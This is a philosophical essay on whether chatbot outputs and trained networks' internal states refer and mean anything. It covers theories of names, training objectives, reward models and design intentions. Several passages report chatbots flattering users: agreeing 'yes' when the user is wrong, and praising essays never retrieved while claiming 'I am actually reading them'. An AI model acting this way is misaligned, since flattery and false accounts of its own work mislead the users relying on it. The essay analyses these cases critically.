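Picking up a name is more demanding, because something must ensure that the newcomer's use continues the earlier use. In people, that is an intention, but Koch argues that a language model's design ensures it, because developers build models "to pick up and henceforth apply words in just the same way" as the training texts. Kripke required the intention to exclude cases like the aardvark, and a model built this way can't decide to rename anything. Koch adds that this depends on how people currently build models, since someone could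 train a system to depart from human usage.

In *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?*, Wheeler objects that Koch misdescribes training. Wheeler says the model processes internet posts only as data about which words tend to follow which, not as sentences. He compares this to counting how often "and" occurs in his philosophy books. Kant and A. J. Ayer expressed thoughts in such books, but those thoughts don't affect the count.

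Training works on statistics, but that doesn't show that it can't pass on reference. Counting the uses of "and" in Kant's writing produces a number, which isn't about anything Kant discussed, whereas training produces a system that prints "Kant" roughly where people writing about Kant would have put it. A photocopier responds only to marks on paper, not to sentences. Lederman and Mahowald argue that this doesn't matter as long as the machine reliably turns words into the same words. They also argue that if a model that counts letters were reliable enough to print real words, those words would have meaning.

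Wheeler also reports that ChatGPT's output contradicts Koch's description of how it works. This is weak evidence, because ChatGPT's descriptions of itself repeat published accounts of how such models work, as its answer to a question from Wheeler confirmed. Those accounts describe the mechanism but do not settle the philosophical question of whether it passes on reference.

Wheeler agrees with Koch that the meaning of a language model's output depends on what people wrote. He borrows a thought experiment from the philosopher Donald Davidson, in which lightning strikes a swamp and accidentally creates an exact duplicate of Davidson. Davidson held that the duplicate's sounds would mean nothing. Wheeler thinks the same of a duplicate of a language model that came about by accident and never learned from human text. It would print the same sentences as the original, but none of them would be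 true. He disagrees with Koch only about how the meaning gets from people's writing to the output. He thinks it does so through the designers, who intended to build a system that uses human posts to give true answers.

Wheeler also thinks that ChatGPT treats names roughly as the older view did, on which a name stands for whatever fits the descriptions attached to it. Suppose every text a model learned from credited Peano with Gödel's proof and said nothing else about him. On the older view, the model's "Peano" would stand for Gödel, and its output "Peano proved the incompleteness of arithmetic" would be true. But a logician who read that output would call it a mistake about Peano, as she would with Luke's message. This suggests that Kripke's picture fits the model's names better.

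### The aardvark and the careless copyist

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, insist on Kripke's condition that the receiver of a name must intend to keep its reference. They report Mandelkern and Linzen's reply that any such intention must be very slight, something like an intention to belong to a linguistic community. On this reply, many speakers couldn't put the intention into words, and there is no clear argument that models lack it.

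Hattiangadi and Schoubye agree that the intention can be unspoken. In their version of the Peano case, Lucy reads about Peano and acquires a concept of him, which explains how she uses his name. If she later called her aardvark "Peano", a new concept would have to explain that use. They think a model has nothing that plays this role, because training teaches it only how likely one fragment of text is to follow others. They also argue that a general intention to follow the community wouldn't be enough, since ambiguous words need more specific intentions.

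Koch answers that something other than an intention can keep the reference steady, as in a photocopier. Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept that photocopies have meaning, but only because the machine leaves the text almost unchanged. If someone copied out Rachel Carson's book *Silent Spring* by hand and made enough bad mistakes, the copy would no longer preserve her meanings. A language model changes its texts far more than this, so on their view it is not a copier, and it also lacks the intentions it would need to be a speaker.

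This is a serious problem for anyone who relies only on the photocopier example. But the name-swapping program also changes a lot, and "Plato was born in 1564" still seems to be about Plato. The careless copyist's mistakes destroy meaning because they are haphazard, but the program swaps names systematically and leaves the rest of the sentence unchanged. So the amount of change may matter less than whether the process keeps words in the roles that people gave them.

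Hattiangadi and Schoubye also have an argument about the test for causal sensitivity. They imagine a community that speaks English*, a language with the grammar of English but very different meanings. If that community's texts had the same statistics as ours, a model trained on them would end up with the same parameters and print the same sentences. They conclude that models are sensitive to statistical patterns that accompany intelligibility, not to intelligibility itself.

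But a photocopier in that community would also print the same pages as one in ours, and its copies would mean what the English* authors meant. The test requires a case where the texts are not intelligible, but readers of English* can understand these texts. The example does show that nothing inside the model determines which of the two languages it prints, as we should expect if the authors determine it.

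### Authors who disagree, joke or are machines

Authors can disagree about facts without disagreeing about what a name stands for. If some authors write that Shakespeare was born in 1564 and others write 1654, they are all writing about the same poet, and a model can inherit the name from any of them.

A name that authors use for different people is a harder case. The philosophers Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever propose that a name in a model's output stands for the main causal source of the information that the model received with it. Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that millions of people are called Muhammad. A model has a single vector, or list of numbers, for "Muhammad", and its main source might be a famous boxer. If so, the name would stand for the boxer even when the model tells another Muhammad his credit score.

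However, the vector is the same only at the start. Later steps in current models adjust it to the surrounding words, so texts about the boxer have most influence when the subject is boxing. The customer with the credit score probably doesn't appear in the training text at all, so the people who wrote that text can give "credit score" its meaning but can't make the message about him. His name reaches the model from the lender's records, so the message is about him for the same reason that the bank's message was about Wheeler.

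Sometimes the context doesn't settle which authors' usage gives a word its meaning. Until the 1970s, many British writers used "billion" for a million million, while Americans used it for a thousand million. If a model learned from both and printed "The war cost a billion pounds" with no further clues, there might be no fact about which number it meant. Mandelkern and Linzen accept that a model's reference could be indeterminate in this way, because it may belong to many speech communities at once, and they think the same happens to people on a smaller scale.

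Authors from different periods can also use the same name for different things. The name "Santa Claus" goes back to a saint, but today it stands for a fictional character. Later authors must therefore be able to change what a name stands for, as the programmers did with MAX_TEMP when they kept using it for minimum temperatures. Otherwise, a chatbot's bedtime story about Santa Claus would be about the saint. The philosopher Gareth Evans allowed for such changes by taking a name to refer to the main source of the information people currently associate with it, and Koch thinks models can also inherit reference if this kind of theory is right.

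Irony affects speaker meaning more than literal meaning. Suppose a woman jokes on a forum that Shakespeare typed his plays on a laptop, to make fun of a badly researched film. Her sentence is literally a false claim about Shakespeare, and a model can inherit that meaning from her words more easily than it can inherit the joke. A photocopy of her post would preserve the joke, because readers could still see where it came from. But if a chatbot makes the same claim to a pupil, nothing connects it to the film, so the pupil gets only the literal claim, which the woman never wanted anyone to believe.

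Some training text has no human author. In the earlier version of their paper, Lederman and Mahowald set aside the automatically generated text that large collections probably include. Their account suggests that text from an older model can pass on whatever meaning that model inherited, just as a photocopy of a photocopy still has the author's meaning, although each round of rewriting may lose some of it. Text with no human meaning behind it has nothing to pass on, just as a photograph of an ant's trail, as Hattiangadi and Schoubye say, means no more than the trail does.

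### Names that no author used

Inheritance also fails where a model invents a name. In novel reference, a new name appears to refer to something that no earlier text used that name for. Lederman and Mahowald produced an example by asking ChatGPT, then running on GPT-4, to pick a historical person, invent a name for them, and give true facts about them without revealing who they were, so that the user could guess.

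The model came up with the name "Marion Starlight" for a person who was born in the 18th century, played a critical role in the French Revolution and became increasingly paranoid. It said Starlight worked with the Committee of Public Safety, which ran the Reign of Terror, and was arrested in the Thermidorian Reaction and executed. Lederman and Mahowald think the name plausibly refers to Maximilien Robespierre, though presumably nobody who contributed to the training text had ever called him that.

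In another task, Lederman and Mahowald ask a model to draw a new picture out of keyboard characters, name its parts, and describe the picture using those names. If it draws a house, calls the chimney "Velp" and prints "Velp leans to the left", no author can have written about Velp, because the chimney didn't exist until the model drew it. They expected models to manage this, but acknowledged in the earlier version that it would take much more work to establish how reliably models do so.

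Some later experiments come close to these tasks. *LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (2026) describes prompts that ask models for short stories in which invented words replace English ones, such as the nouns or the main verbs. *A Comparative Approach to Assessing Linguistic Creativity of Large Language Models* (2025) had models and 24 students of English rename familiar ideas, as in "fur missiles" for angry small dogs. Both test whether models can coin words, but neither tests whether a coined name comes to refer to one particular thing. A reader can also work out "fur missiles" from the ordinary meanings of its parts, but can't do this with "Marion Starlight".

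*Would you still call this Dax?* (2026), which taught made-up names to models that process both images and text, is closer to the picture task. The names were for familiar objects, objects that combined features of two familiar ones, or entirely new objects. The models used the made-up names least for familiar objects, where GPT-4o Mini strongly preferred the usual word, and most for new ones. Models that adopted a name tended to keep using it as the picture changed, though less often as the changes grew. So models can attach a new name to a new thing, at least to some extent. But the experimenters chose these names and what they stood for, so their intentions could explain what the names refer to, whereas nobody chose "Marion Starlight" for Robespierre.

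Perhaps the new name, "Marion Starlight", gets its reference from old words. Kripke allows people to introduce a name by a description, and Koch thinks a model could in principle do the same. "French Revolution" and "Committee of Public Safety" would get their reference from the training text, and "Marion Starlight" would stand for whoever fits the description. But on the standard theory, somebody must intend the name to stand for that person, and the people who wrote the training text had no such intention. The description is also less specific than it looks, since most of the facts about Starlight also fit Louis de Saint-Just and Georges Couthon, who sat on the Committee of Public Safety with Robespierre and were guillotined with him.

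Lederman and Mahowald consider whether human raters, the model's creators, the user or a reader could supply the missing intention, and they find difficulties with each. They think the simplest solution would be for the model to have intentions of its own. The alternatives are to explain how a name can come to refer to something without anyone intending it to, or to accept that the new names mean nothing. They have some sympathy with the last option, which would let them keep their account of copied meaning for everything else a model writes. But in the game, the user had to guess who Starlight was, and "Robespierre" can't be the right answer if the name stands for nobody.

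## Developers who set the training objective

No one who wrote the training text used "Marion Starlight" for Robespierre, so if people gave the name its meaning, they did so later. The developers who trained the model are obvious candidates, because they built it for a purpose, just as a manufacturer builds a thermometer to measure temperature.

To judge what developers contribute, we need to separate their goal, their training objective and the trained model. Only the goal is an intention, for example that the system should answer questions truthfully. The objective has to be a formula that a computer can calculate, and nobody knows how to calculate truth in general. The model is a large set of numbers that the objective helped to shape, and its behaviour may fit neither the goal nor the objective.

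### What next-word prediction rewards

In the first stage of training, the model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to each possible next word. The procedure compares these probabilities with the word that actually comes next, and calculates a loss:

loss = −ln(probability the model gave to the actual next word)

If the model gave the actual word a probability of 1, the loss is 0, and the loss grows without limit as the probability approaches 0. After each comparison, the procedure changes the model's numbers slightly to make the actual word more probable in that context.

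Suppose the collected text includes a forum for people who think the Earth is flat, and many posts contain the words "The Earth is". One model gives "flat" a probability of 0.8, "round" 0.1 and "hollow" 0.1. Another model swaps the probabilities of "flat" and "round".

| Model's probabilities | Loss if the post says "flat" | Loss if it says "round" | Loss if it says "hollow" |
|---|---|---|---|
| flat 0.8, round 0.1, hollow 0.1 | 0.22 | 2.30 | 2.30 |
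| flat 0.1, round 0.8, hollow 0.1 | 2.30 | 0.22 | 2.30 |

If 80 out of 100 posts say "flat", 10 say "round" and 10 say "hollow", the first model has an average loss of 0.64 and the second has 2.09. On this forum, the objective strongly favours "flat", which is false and which the developers don't want their chatbot to assert. The same formula would favour "round" in an astronomy textbook, because it rewards a model for matching what people wrote in each kind of text, whether or not it is true.

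The developers haven't made a mistake. They may want the model to learn how all sorts of people write, including people who are wrong, and plan to train it later to give better answers.

The training objective sets a standard that the model can fail to meet, but it doesn't pass the error test, because that standard isn't truth. If a post in the training data says "The Earth is flat", a model that gave "round" a probability of 0.8 after "The Earth is" gets a high loss, although "The Earth is round" is true. So if "The Earth is flat" is false when a chatbot prints it, something other than the loss must make it false.

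### Scores from human raters

Developers usually train the model further on human ratings. Collecting a rating for every output would be too slow, so they use the ratings to fit a second model, called a reward model, which predicts what raters would prefer. In a common method, it gives each answer a score, and the difference between two scores determines the predicted choice:

probability that a rater prefers A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

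Suppose a user asks when Shakespeare was born. The reward model gives a score of 2 to answer A, which states the year in one short sentence, and a score of 1 to answer B, which praises the question first. From these scores, it predicts a 0.73 probability that a rater will choose A. The developers fit the scores with the same kind of loss as before, which is 0.31 if the rater chose A and 1.31 if she chose B. They then adjust the chatbot so that its answers tend to get high scores.

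A rater judges a particular answer but doesn't decide what it means. To judge that "Shakespeare was born in 1564" is true, she must already understand it as an English sentence about Shakespeare. Her verdict affects later users only as part of a score that combines many people's choices.

The combined score may not match anyone's view. Imagine that three raters compare a short answer, a detailed answer and a cautious answer:

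- Rater 1 prefers short to detailed, and detailed to cautious
- Rater 2 prefers detailed to cautious, and cautious to short
- Rater 3 prefers cautious to short, and short to detailed

Two of the three raters prefer short to detailed, two prefer detailed to cautious, and two prefer cautious to short. No set of scores can reproduce this circle, so the formula fits best when the reward model gives all three answers the same score, even though each rater had a definite preference. Stone and Stojnić make a related point when they recommend the economist Kenneth Arrow to developers who want to align chatbots with "human values". Arrow proved that no method of combining people's preferences can meet a few plausible conditions of fairness unless one person dictates the result.

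Training on a reward model can also produce behaviour that nobody wanted. Stone and Stojnić imagine a user who asks which of two claims is right and adds that she thinks it's the first. The chatbot prints "Yes" and then names the correct claim, even when it's the second. The reward model may favour answers that contain "yes", whatever the word conveys in context. No developer or rater meant to tell this user that she was right when she was wrong. But readers can see that the answer is faulty, because "yes" still expresses agreement in English.

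They also discuss a real conversation that the writer Amanda Guinzburg published in 2025. She had asked ChatGPT to help her choose essays to send to a literary agent. When she shared a link to one, it called the essay "a stunning piece" without having retrieved the text. The developers presumably wanted useful advice, but the raters probably preferred friendly answers, and the result was this praise. If the reward determined what the sentence meant, "a stunning piece" might mean only something like "please rate this highly". But Guinzburg could complain about the answer because it had its ordinary meaning.

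### Built to give true answers

Developers' goal in building a system could still help give its outputs meaning. Wheeler argues in *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* that a language model's outputs can be true or false because its designers built it to give true answers to people's queries.

Wheeler's examples are his thermostat, which displays "The temperature is 70.3 F", and his printer, which displays a warning that its cartridge is running low. Neither machine has intentions, but people designed both to produce true statements, and they do when they work as intended. Wheeler thinks that marks are true, and not merely interpretable as true, when a purpose played the right part in their origin.

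Wheeler borrows the term "proper function" from the philosopher Ruth Millikan. A thing's proper function is what it is supposed to do, which may differ from what it actually does. Millikan used evolution to explain how words can be supposed to refer to things even though no one designed them to. Wheeler points out that language models do have designers, and he thinks the designers achieved what they intended, since the models use words as they are supposed to.

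His view explains errors well. If the thermostat displays 70.3 in a freezing room, it is failing to do what its makers built it for, and so is a chatbot that gives the wrong year for Shakespeare's birth. The next-word objective can't explain the chatbot's error, because predicting a wrong year would count as a success if it matched the training text.

But a purpose of giving true answers can't explain what the answers mean, because a sentence must mean something before it can be true. The thermostat's makers settled the meaning separately, by choosing the words "The temperature is" and arranging for the number to follow the temperature in the room. A chatbot's developers don't do this for the sentences it prints. At most, they intend it to print true sentences of English, with whatever meanings English gives them.

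Some designers want their system to give false answers, like the engineers of Nickel's misleading navigation system, and the deception works only if the words have their ordinary meaning. So a chatbot's sentences could have meaning even if nobody built it to give true answers.

Wheeler could answer that the relevant intention is broader. He says that design intentions create a competent producer of language when the resulting system uses words as people use them in the training text. Even a chatbot built to lie would meet this condition, since it would use "born" and "1654" in the normal way. But on this version, the designers intend the system to follow other people's usage. That usage determines what "born" means, and the designers only connect it to the output.

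### A standard tied to the world

Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, give training on human feedback a larger role. They ask how the vectors (long lists of numbers) inside a language model could be about anything in the world when the model has received only text. Unlike Wheeler, they ask whether a model's states and outputs have original content, which they call intrinsic meaning.

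*The Vector Grounding Problem* (2026), the published version of the paper, sets two conditions. A state must stand in the right causal and informational relation to something in the world, and a history of selection must have given it the function of carrying this information. Smoke carries information about fire, but smoke without fire isn't a mistake, because smoke has no function. On theories of this kind, a cell in the visual system that evolution selected for detecting edges makes a mistake if it responds when there is no edge.

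Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that text gives models an indirect link to the world, since people wrote it in response to the world. The harder condition for meaning is the history of selection. They distinguish a model's proximate function, predicting the next word, from its ultimate functions, the broader things it achieves by predicting words. Success at predicting words depends only on the text, whereas success at an ultimate function such as describing the world accurately depends on the facts.

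In their account, training on human feedback supplies such a function. Some of the prompts are factual questions with only one true answer, and raters usually follow norms that include truthfulness. Raters therefore tend to prefer true answers, and training preserves the internal states that help produce them. If the trained model gives Shakespeare's birth year as 1654, it has failed at something training selected it to do, so it misrepresents the world.

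A model that often invents facts could still have the function of stating them correctly. Similarly, prey animals often react to predators that aren't there, because a false alarm does much less harm than a missed predator. Their alarm can be about predators even if it is usually wrong.

A difficulty is that the raters' rankings depend on what they believe. For example, the Hundred Years' War lasted 116 years, from 1337 to 1453, but a rater who doesn't check might prefer an answer that says it lasted 100. If many raters do so, training will favour the false answer. It is then unclear whether the model was selected for giving true answers, with some mistakes by careless raters, or for giving answers that raters think are true.

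The record of rankings fits both descriptions of the model's function, just as the drinks machine's mechanism fitted two descriptions of what it detects. The record may even fit the second description better, because the rankings affected the model directly, whereas the facts affected it only through the raters' beliefs. As with the machine, people's intentions could settle which description is correct. The developers instructed raters to prefer true answers, and by that standard a rater who carelessly preferred a false one made a mistake.

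Appealing to developers' intentions would help Coelho Mollo and Millière explain errors, but it makes the content look more derived. They reply to a similar worry that meaning can depend on people and still be intrinsic. Most people know about enriched uranium only from others, yet their thoughts are about uranium, however anyone else interprets them. This is a good answer to the complaint that the model's information is second-hand. It helps less if people's intentions are needed to determine what counts as getting things right, because nobody has to decide on a standard for most people's thoughts about uranium.

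In a blog post about the paper, Coelho Mollo and Millière write that the content of a model's states may not line up with human concepts, since its training was so unlike human learning. A reader, Wojciech Kryszak, commented that engineers also tune simple controllers, such as those that keep a machine at a set temperature, until their internal states guide them to success. He wrote that a human judges the success of both controllers and language models, and asked what makes a language model different. Greater complexity alone doesn't seem to be an answer.

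### Models without any human feedback

Lederman and Mahowald object that base models, which have had no training on human feedback, also seem to produce meaningful text. Suppose a base model continues "Shakespeare was born in" with "1564". Its developers then train it on human ratings, which raises the probability of this continuation from 0.90 to 0.93. It would be strange if such a small increase turned a meaningless sentence into a truth about Shakespeare.

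Coelho Mollo and Millière allow that predicting text may sometimes be enough to give a model's internal states meaning. The same fact can be worded in many ways, so a model can often predict text more efficiently by tracking the fact than by memorising the wordings. Training would then select states for carrying information about the facts. But they make this claim tentatively and mainly for narrow domains such as board games, where fixed rules determine what is correct.

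They also suggest that a prompt can set a temporary standard. In one experiment they describe, the prompt gave a model the numerical codes for several colours, and the model had to supply the codes for others. The model could get these wrong whether or not it had received human feedback. However, this standard comes from the person who wrote the prompt and lasts only as long as the conversation.

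Neither suggestion covers an ordinary sentence about Shakespeare from a base model. So if base models' sentences have meaning, human feedback can't be what gives sentences their meaning in general. This objection won't persuade someone who thinks that no language model's outputs mean anything, as Hattiangadi and Schoubye's arguments suggest.

The objection is also weaker against a claim about internal states alone. A base model's sentence could get its meaning from the people who wrote the training text even if the model's internal states lacked the function of tracking the facts. Coelho Mollo and Millière mostly discuss internal states, but the objection does apply when they extend the claim to the outputs those states help produce.

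### One model and two teams

Lederman and Mahowald also object to treating developers' intentions as the source of meaning. They imagine two teams that create "the same" model. Team A wants it only to measure how probable sentences are, for use in another program, and Team B wants a chatbot.

For instance, Team A might be working on speech recognition. "I want a racket" and "I want to rack it" can sound almost identical, and the model helps by showing which is more likely after a remark about tennis. Nobody on Team A cares what the model would print if it wrote text of its own. Suppose someone asks both copies the same question and both print "Shakespeare was born in 1564". If the developers' intentions gave the outputs their meaning, only Team B's copy would have printed a meaningful sentence, which Lederman and Mahowald find odd.

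A defender of design intentions could point out that identical objects often differ in derived content. Suppose two people make identical glass tubes of coloured alcohol with the same marks. One made hers to show the temperature, and the other made his as an ornament, with the marks as decoration. It isn't odd to say that only her tube shows the temperature.

Unlike the marks on the tube, which mean nothing until somebody gives them a meaning, "Shakespeare" and "born" had meanings long before either team started work. Team A didn't have to supply those meanings, so its lack of interest doesn't remove them. The case therefore counts strongly against the view that developers give ordinary words their meaning.

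It counts less strongly against them for new names. If both copies print "Marion Starlight" with the same description, neither English nor the training text makes the name stand for Robespierre. A new name is more like the marks on the tube, so Team B's purpose might matter. Team B might have intended any name its chatbot introduces to stand for whoever fits the accompanying description. Lederman and Mahowald would still say that Team A's copy refers to the same man, but someone who accepts the different verdicts on the two tubes could reasonably disagree.

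Even so, real developers probably didn't have such a precise intention. If Team B only wanted the chatbot to write sensible replies, that intention doesn't determine who Starlight is. Even the precise intention wouldn't determine whether Starlight is Robespierre or one of the two colleagues who fit most of the same description.

### Designing a chatbot without choosing its sentences

Stone and Stojnić explain why developers' intentions contribute so little to the meaning of a chatbot's output. A chatbot usually starts with no information it has to express, and no part of it pairs facts with phrases the way the weather programmer's rules did. They conclude that the engineers who design a chatbot do not design the form and content of its output.

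In one of their examples, ChatGPT invited Guinzburg to send "those pieces", which seems to refer to her essays. No engineer had decided that the system would need to mention the essays or that it should call them "those pieces", whereas the designers of a bank's form letter do choose the word "you".

A developer might have a very general intention, that every phrase should stand for whatever an English speaker would take it to stand for in the conversation. This intention would pass the specificity test, because it gives "those pieces" a definite meaning in Guinzburg's conversation and a different one in somebody else's. But it does so by referring to English usage and the conversation, as Wheeler's broader intention does. If we took away the developer's intention and kept the usage and the conversation, it is hard to see what meaning the phrase would lose.

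Developers can connect newer chatbots to a search tool or a database, so that they paraphrase information they have just retrieved. A chatbot that looks up a timetable and prints "The next train leaves at 9:40" resembles the forecasting program more closely, because its developers chose the timetable as the source and meant the answers to agree with it. By that standard, the sentence is wrong if the timetable says 9:50. But nobody paired that timetable entry with those words. Stone and Stojnić think that additions like these constrain the output without changing how the system selects it, and that this selection still depends on the reward model.

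### What a published specification adds

Developers also publish documents that describe how their chatbots should behave. These are much better evidence of intentions than a loss or a reward model, because they state in words what the company wants.

One example is the constitution that Anthropic published for Claude in January 2026 and uses in training. It says its honesty norms apply to sincere assertions. If a user asks for a persuasive essay or sets up a role-play, Claude isn't lying when it writes claims that it wouldn't make in its own voice.

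Suppose Claude writes "Francis Bacon wrote Shakespeare's plays" twice, once in reply to a sincere question about their authorship and once in a persuasive essay a student requested for a debate. In both cases the sentence is about the same two men, and it is false if Bacon didn't write the plays. Only the first output breaches the constitution's honesty norms. The passage is therefore about what an output counts as doing, and it presupposes what the output means.

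A company can't turn an output into an assertion by declaring it one, any more than an engineer can make a procedure draw conclusions by naming it CONCLUDE. But a published document can change what people are entitled to expect. If Anthropic says publicly that Claude should sincerely assert only what it believes to be true, a user who receives a false answer can complain that the system has failed by the company's own standard, even if Claude has no beliefs and so, strictly speaking, asserts nothing.

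A specification could do more for a word whose ordinary meaning leaves something open. In English, "I" normally stands for whoever is speaking or writing, but it is unclear what that is when a chatbot prints it. If a chatbot prints "I can't open links", the sentence might be true of the language model, which only produces text, and false of the whole product, which includes a web browser. If the developers announced that "I" stands for the whole product, and trained the system to use the word that way, their decision could settle that the sentence was false. The decision would cover only one word, but it is the kind the weather programmer made when she chose what 225 should stand for.

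Such a decision wouldn't have made ChatGPT's answer to Guinzburg true, though. When she asked whether it was really reading her essays, it printed "I am actually reading them". Neither the language model nor the product as a whole had retrieved them, so the sentence was false whichever of the two "I" referred to.

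## Internal states written by hand and internal states formed in training

A developer who decides what "I" stands for settles the meaning of a word that users read. But users never see most of the symbols and numbers in a computer, and for these it matters a great deal whether people wrote the system by hand or trained it.

Suppose two teams each make software that reads handwritten digits. The first team writes rules by hand. One programmer notices that nines usually have a closed loop at the top and that fours often don't, so she writes a procedure that traces the ink and stores a 1 in a particular place in memory if the top is closed and a 0 if it is open. The second team trains a neural network, a large set of adjustable numbers, on thousands of images until it usually gives the right answer. Afterwards a researcher inspects the network and finds that one internal value tends to be high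 for nines and low for fours. She wonders whether it stands for a closed top.

The first team chose the meaning and then built a mechanism to fit it. In the second team's network, training formed the mechanism, and somebody looked for a meaning afterward. So people correct different things when the meaning and the mechanism don't match. If the hand-written program stores 1 for a four with an open top, its procedure has a bug, and the programmer fixes it. If the network's value is high for the same four, the researcher may have guessed the meaning wrong, and she changes her description.

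### Ten labels for a digit reader

*The Importance of Understanding Deep Learning* describes the second team's task, which is to sort pictures of 28 by 28 pixels into ten classes, from 0 to 9. An output is correct if it agrees with people's judgement about which digit the picture shows.

A small network for this task might have 784 inputs, one for each pixel, 32 hidden units and ten output units. Each hidden unit multiplies each pixel's value by a separate number (a weight), adds up the results and passes on the total if it is positive. The output units do the same with the hidden units' values, but also pass on negative totals. With one extra constant for each unit, the network has 25,450 adjustable numbers, which all start out random.

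The developers also write a label table that pairs output unit A with "0", unit B with "1", and so on up to unit J with "9". Any of the 3,628,800 possible pairings would work, as long as the developers chose it before training. When the network receives a picture of a nine, the training procedure adjusts the weights to raise J's score relative to the others, because the developers paired J with "9". If they reversed the table after training, nearly all the answers would be wrong, although the network itself would be unchanged.

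This table gives the output units their content much as the weather programmer's decision gave 225 its content. The developers' intention is definite, and it shapes the output through training. It also makes mistakes possible, since a network that gives J the highest score for a picture of a four has misclassified it as a nine.

The developers wrote no table for the hidden units. Søgaard, in *On the Opacity of Deep Neural Networks*, describes the parameters of such networks as having no defined meaning. A hidden unit can still do something recognisable. A simple example involves only two of them, P and Q, three of the output units, and two pictures, the first of a nine and the second of a four.

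| Output unit | Weight from P | Weight from Q | Score for the first picture (P = 2.0, Q = 0.5) | Score for the second picture (P = 0.2, Q = 1.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E, labelled "4" | −1.0 | 2.0 | −1.00 | 2.80 |
| H, labelled "7" | −0.5 | 0.5 | −0.75 | 0.65 |
| J, labelled "9" | 1.5 | 1.0 | 3.50 | 1.80 |

The network gets both pictures right. A high value of P raises the score for nine and lowers the score for four, so P may well be related to closed tops. But nobody chose P for this role. If the developers swapped P and Q, along with all their weights, the network would give the same answers. If they trained it again from different random numbers, another unit might do what P does now, or several units might do it together. By contrast, swapping output units E and J without changing the table would make the system report nines as fours.

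So the developers' intentions about P fail the first of the four tests, because the developers had none. Real networks are usually harder to describe than this one. Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models, points out that single units, and even whole layers, don't always match one computation that people can interpret, so it can be unclear which parts of a large language model a label table should list.

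Developers can assign a meaning to a hidden unit. They could ask people to judge whether each digit has a closed top and train P to match these judgements as well. P would then stand for a closed top because the developers decided it should, and the researcher who found it high for an open-topped four would have found an error in the network. So learned systems can have internal states with assigned meanings, though most of their states have none.

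### Minerals in Roman concrete

In *Do opaque algorithms have functions?* (2024), Hurshman argues that the parts of opaque neural networks have no functions that derive from anyone's intentions. According to a summary in *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics*, this is because engineers lack the necessary beliefs about how the parts work. A clockmaker can intend a spring to drive the hands because he knows what springs do. The engineers who trained the digit reader intended it to read digits, but they knew P only as one of 32 units.

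Coelho Mollo and Millière's theory, among others, explains an internal state's content by its function. If Hurshman is right, then on such a theory the developers' intentions could give content to the ten output units but not to the 32 hidden ones.

*Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics*, a conference talk abstract, rejects Hurshman's conclusion. The programme of the European Society for Philosophy and Psychology (ESPP, 2026) lists the talk for 2 July 2026 under the name of Iwan Williams, a philosopher at the University of Copenhagen who also wrote *Chatting with Bots* with Bayne.

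Williams's main example is ancient Roman concrete, which lasts unusually long in seawater. Modern researchers traced this to certain minerals that form plate-like structures, which resist fractures. The Romans could not have conceived of these structures. Williams nevertheless thinks the minerals had the function of forming them, because that is how they helped the concrete do what the Romans wanted.

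He generalises the example first to whole systems and then to their parts. A system has a deployment function if people design, deploy or use it to do something. If a company offers a chatbot to answer factual questions, answering them is its function, whatever task its developers trained it on. A part of a system has a deployment function if it contributes to the system's function by doing something in particular. If a post office uses the digit reader to sort letters, and P helps by carrying information about closed tops, then carrying that information is P's function.

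On this account, a person's intention can help give P content even if the person has never heard of P. The thermometer maker's general intention worked differently, because it included a scale that assigned a temperature to every reading. The post office's intention covers only sorting letters. P's role in sorting depends on how the network works, which somebody could find out later.

Hurshman's view and Williams's disagree about whether something can have a function its maker doesn't know about. Suppose a Roman builder's batch of concrete lacked the right minerals and crumbled in the harbour. Williams can say that the mixture lacked something it should have had. If functions require beliefs, one can reply that only the concrete was supposed to do anything, and that the minerals were just the cause of its success. This reply is consistent, but it has the odd consequence that the minerals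 in a Roman pier had no function for two thousand years and might have acquired one when engineers read about them and began to rely on them.

However, the example shows more about functions than about content. The minerals had a function, if Williams is right, but they were not about anything. A hidden unit differs from them only if its function is to carry information, and showing that a particular unit has such a function requires a further argument.

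It is also disputable whether intentions give artifacts their functions. Eaton (2020), in *Artifacts and Their Functions*, reports that people typically think an artifact's function depends on what its maker intended, and argues that this view is fatally flawed. Williams also counts the intentions of deployers and users, but his account would still face a serious problem if no one's intentions could give an artifact its function.

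### What training keeps

The main rival account relies on selected functions, which a system's parts get from a history of evolution or training. Coelho Mollo and Millière's theory is one example, and Williams also names Butlin's *Sharing Our Concepts with Machines* (2023) and Goldstein and Levinstein's *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024). In Williams's illustration, a kind of brain activity in today's frogs represents flies because it helped their ancestors survive and breed by carrying information about flies.

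In the digit reader, this would go roughly as follows. P starts with random weights and happens to be slightly higher for closed tops. Whenever a nine comes up, training strengthens the connection from P to J and P's response to pixels that help close the top. When a four comes up, a high P makes the answer worse, so training weakens it. After thousands of pictures, P responds clearly to closed tops because this response improved the network's answers. Training gradually stabilises a single P, whereas evolution chooses between competing copies, so training is closer to how an animal learns from feedback.

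Both accounts supply a standard of correctness. On the historical account, P is supposed to do what training kept it for. Williams's standard comes from the people who use the system. The digit reader is supposed to read digits, so a part that stops making its usual contribution is malfunctioning. Williams contrasts both accounts with a weaker notion, the role function, which is whatever a part contributes to some ability of the whole. If P broke, its role would change, but this notion gives no grounds for calling the new role worse.

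The historical account has an advantage when a part has never worked. Suppose a copying error ruins P in one post office's copy of the network before anyone switches it on. On the historical account, this P is faulty because training kept the original P for tracking closed tops, and the copy inherits that history. It is less clear what Williams should say, because this P has never contributed to sorting letters. He could perhaps appeal to the other copies in use, where P works.

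Both accounts also allow for misrepresentation. If P is high for a four with an open top, it has failed to carry the information it has the job of carrying. But on both accounts, whether P has failed depends on how we describe its job, as with the drinks machine. The job might be to track closed tops or to track a lot of ink near the top of the picture.

Williams thinks the accounts differ in how useful they are to researchers who study the inner workings of AI models. These researchers want to predict failures, repair faulty behaviour and build models that serve people better. Those aims mostly concern what a model does for us now, so he thinks the standard should not come from its training history.

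Williams had made a more cautious version of this argument in a seminar announced for 26 November 2025 (Umeå University, *Innehållsbestämning för AI-representationer*, 2025). He started with structural correspondences, as when the distances between a model's internal states for several cities match the distances between the cities. He argued that such a match can help make the states about the cities, but only if it helps explain why the model succeeds. Many philosophers say that what counts as success is whatever training selected for, but Williams tentatively suggested that it is success on our terms, in the setting where people use the system.

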